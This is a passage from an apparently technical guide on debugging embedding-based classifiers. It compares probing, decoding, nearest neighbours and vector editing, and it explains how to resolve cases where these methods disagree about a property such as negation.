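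Probing comes next, once there is a specific property to test. If the errors already suggest one, such as negation, the engineer can skip the other methods and probe for it. When the property is known, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying a well-tuned probe on the original vectors before using an SAE. If the probe does better than a text-only classifier, the engineer can erase the property and check whether the label or score changes.

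The methods sometimes disagree. If a probe detects a negation that is missing from the decoded text, the probe is usually more reliable, provided it passed its controls. If the decoder returns "not" but the probe doesn't detect a negation, the decoder may have guessed the word, or the probe may have been too weak. The engineer can run the decoded text through the classifier with and without "not" and see which version's vector is closer to the original vector.

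If the neighbours suggest that "not" is a cue for praise but erasing negation has no effect, the engineer should first check that the erasure was complete. If it was, the current head does not rely on the cue. The neighbours may still reveal a risk in the training data, as the refitted toy head shows.

A probe may also find a property even though editing the vector doesn't correct the error. The engineer can try the edit at several strengths and layers. If changing a word in the text changes the label but editing the vector does not, the word matters and the vector edit probably missed part of its effect.

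A failed probe does not prove that a vector is irrelevant either. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which three decoding methods could not find the answer in a model's activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where this happened, a vector taken from the model still steered its output.

All three methods can agree and still be wrong, because they rely on the same hidden representations. So the engineer should edit the suspected words in the error and its control, and check that the labels change as the explanation predicts.
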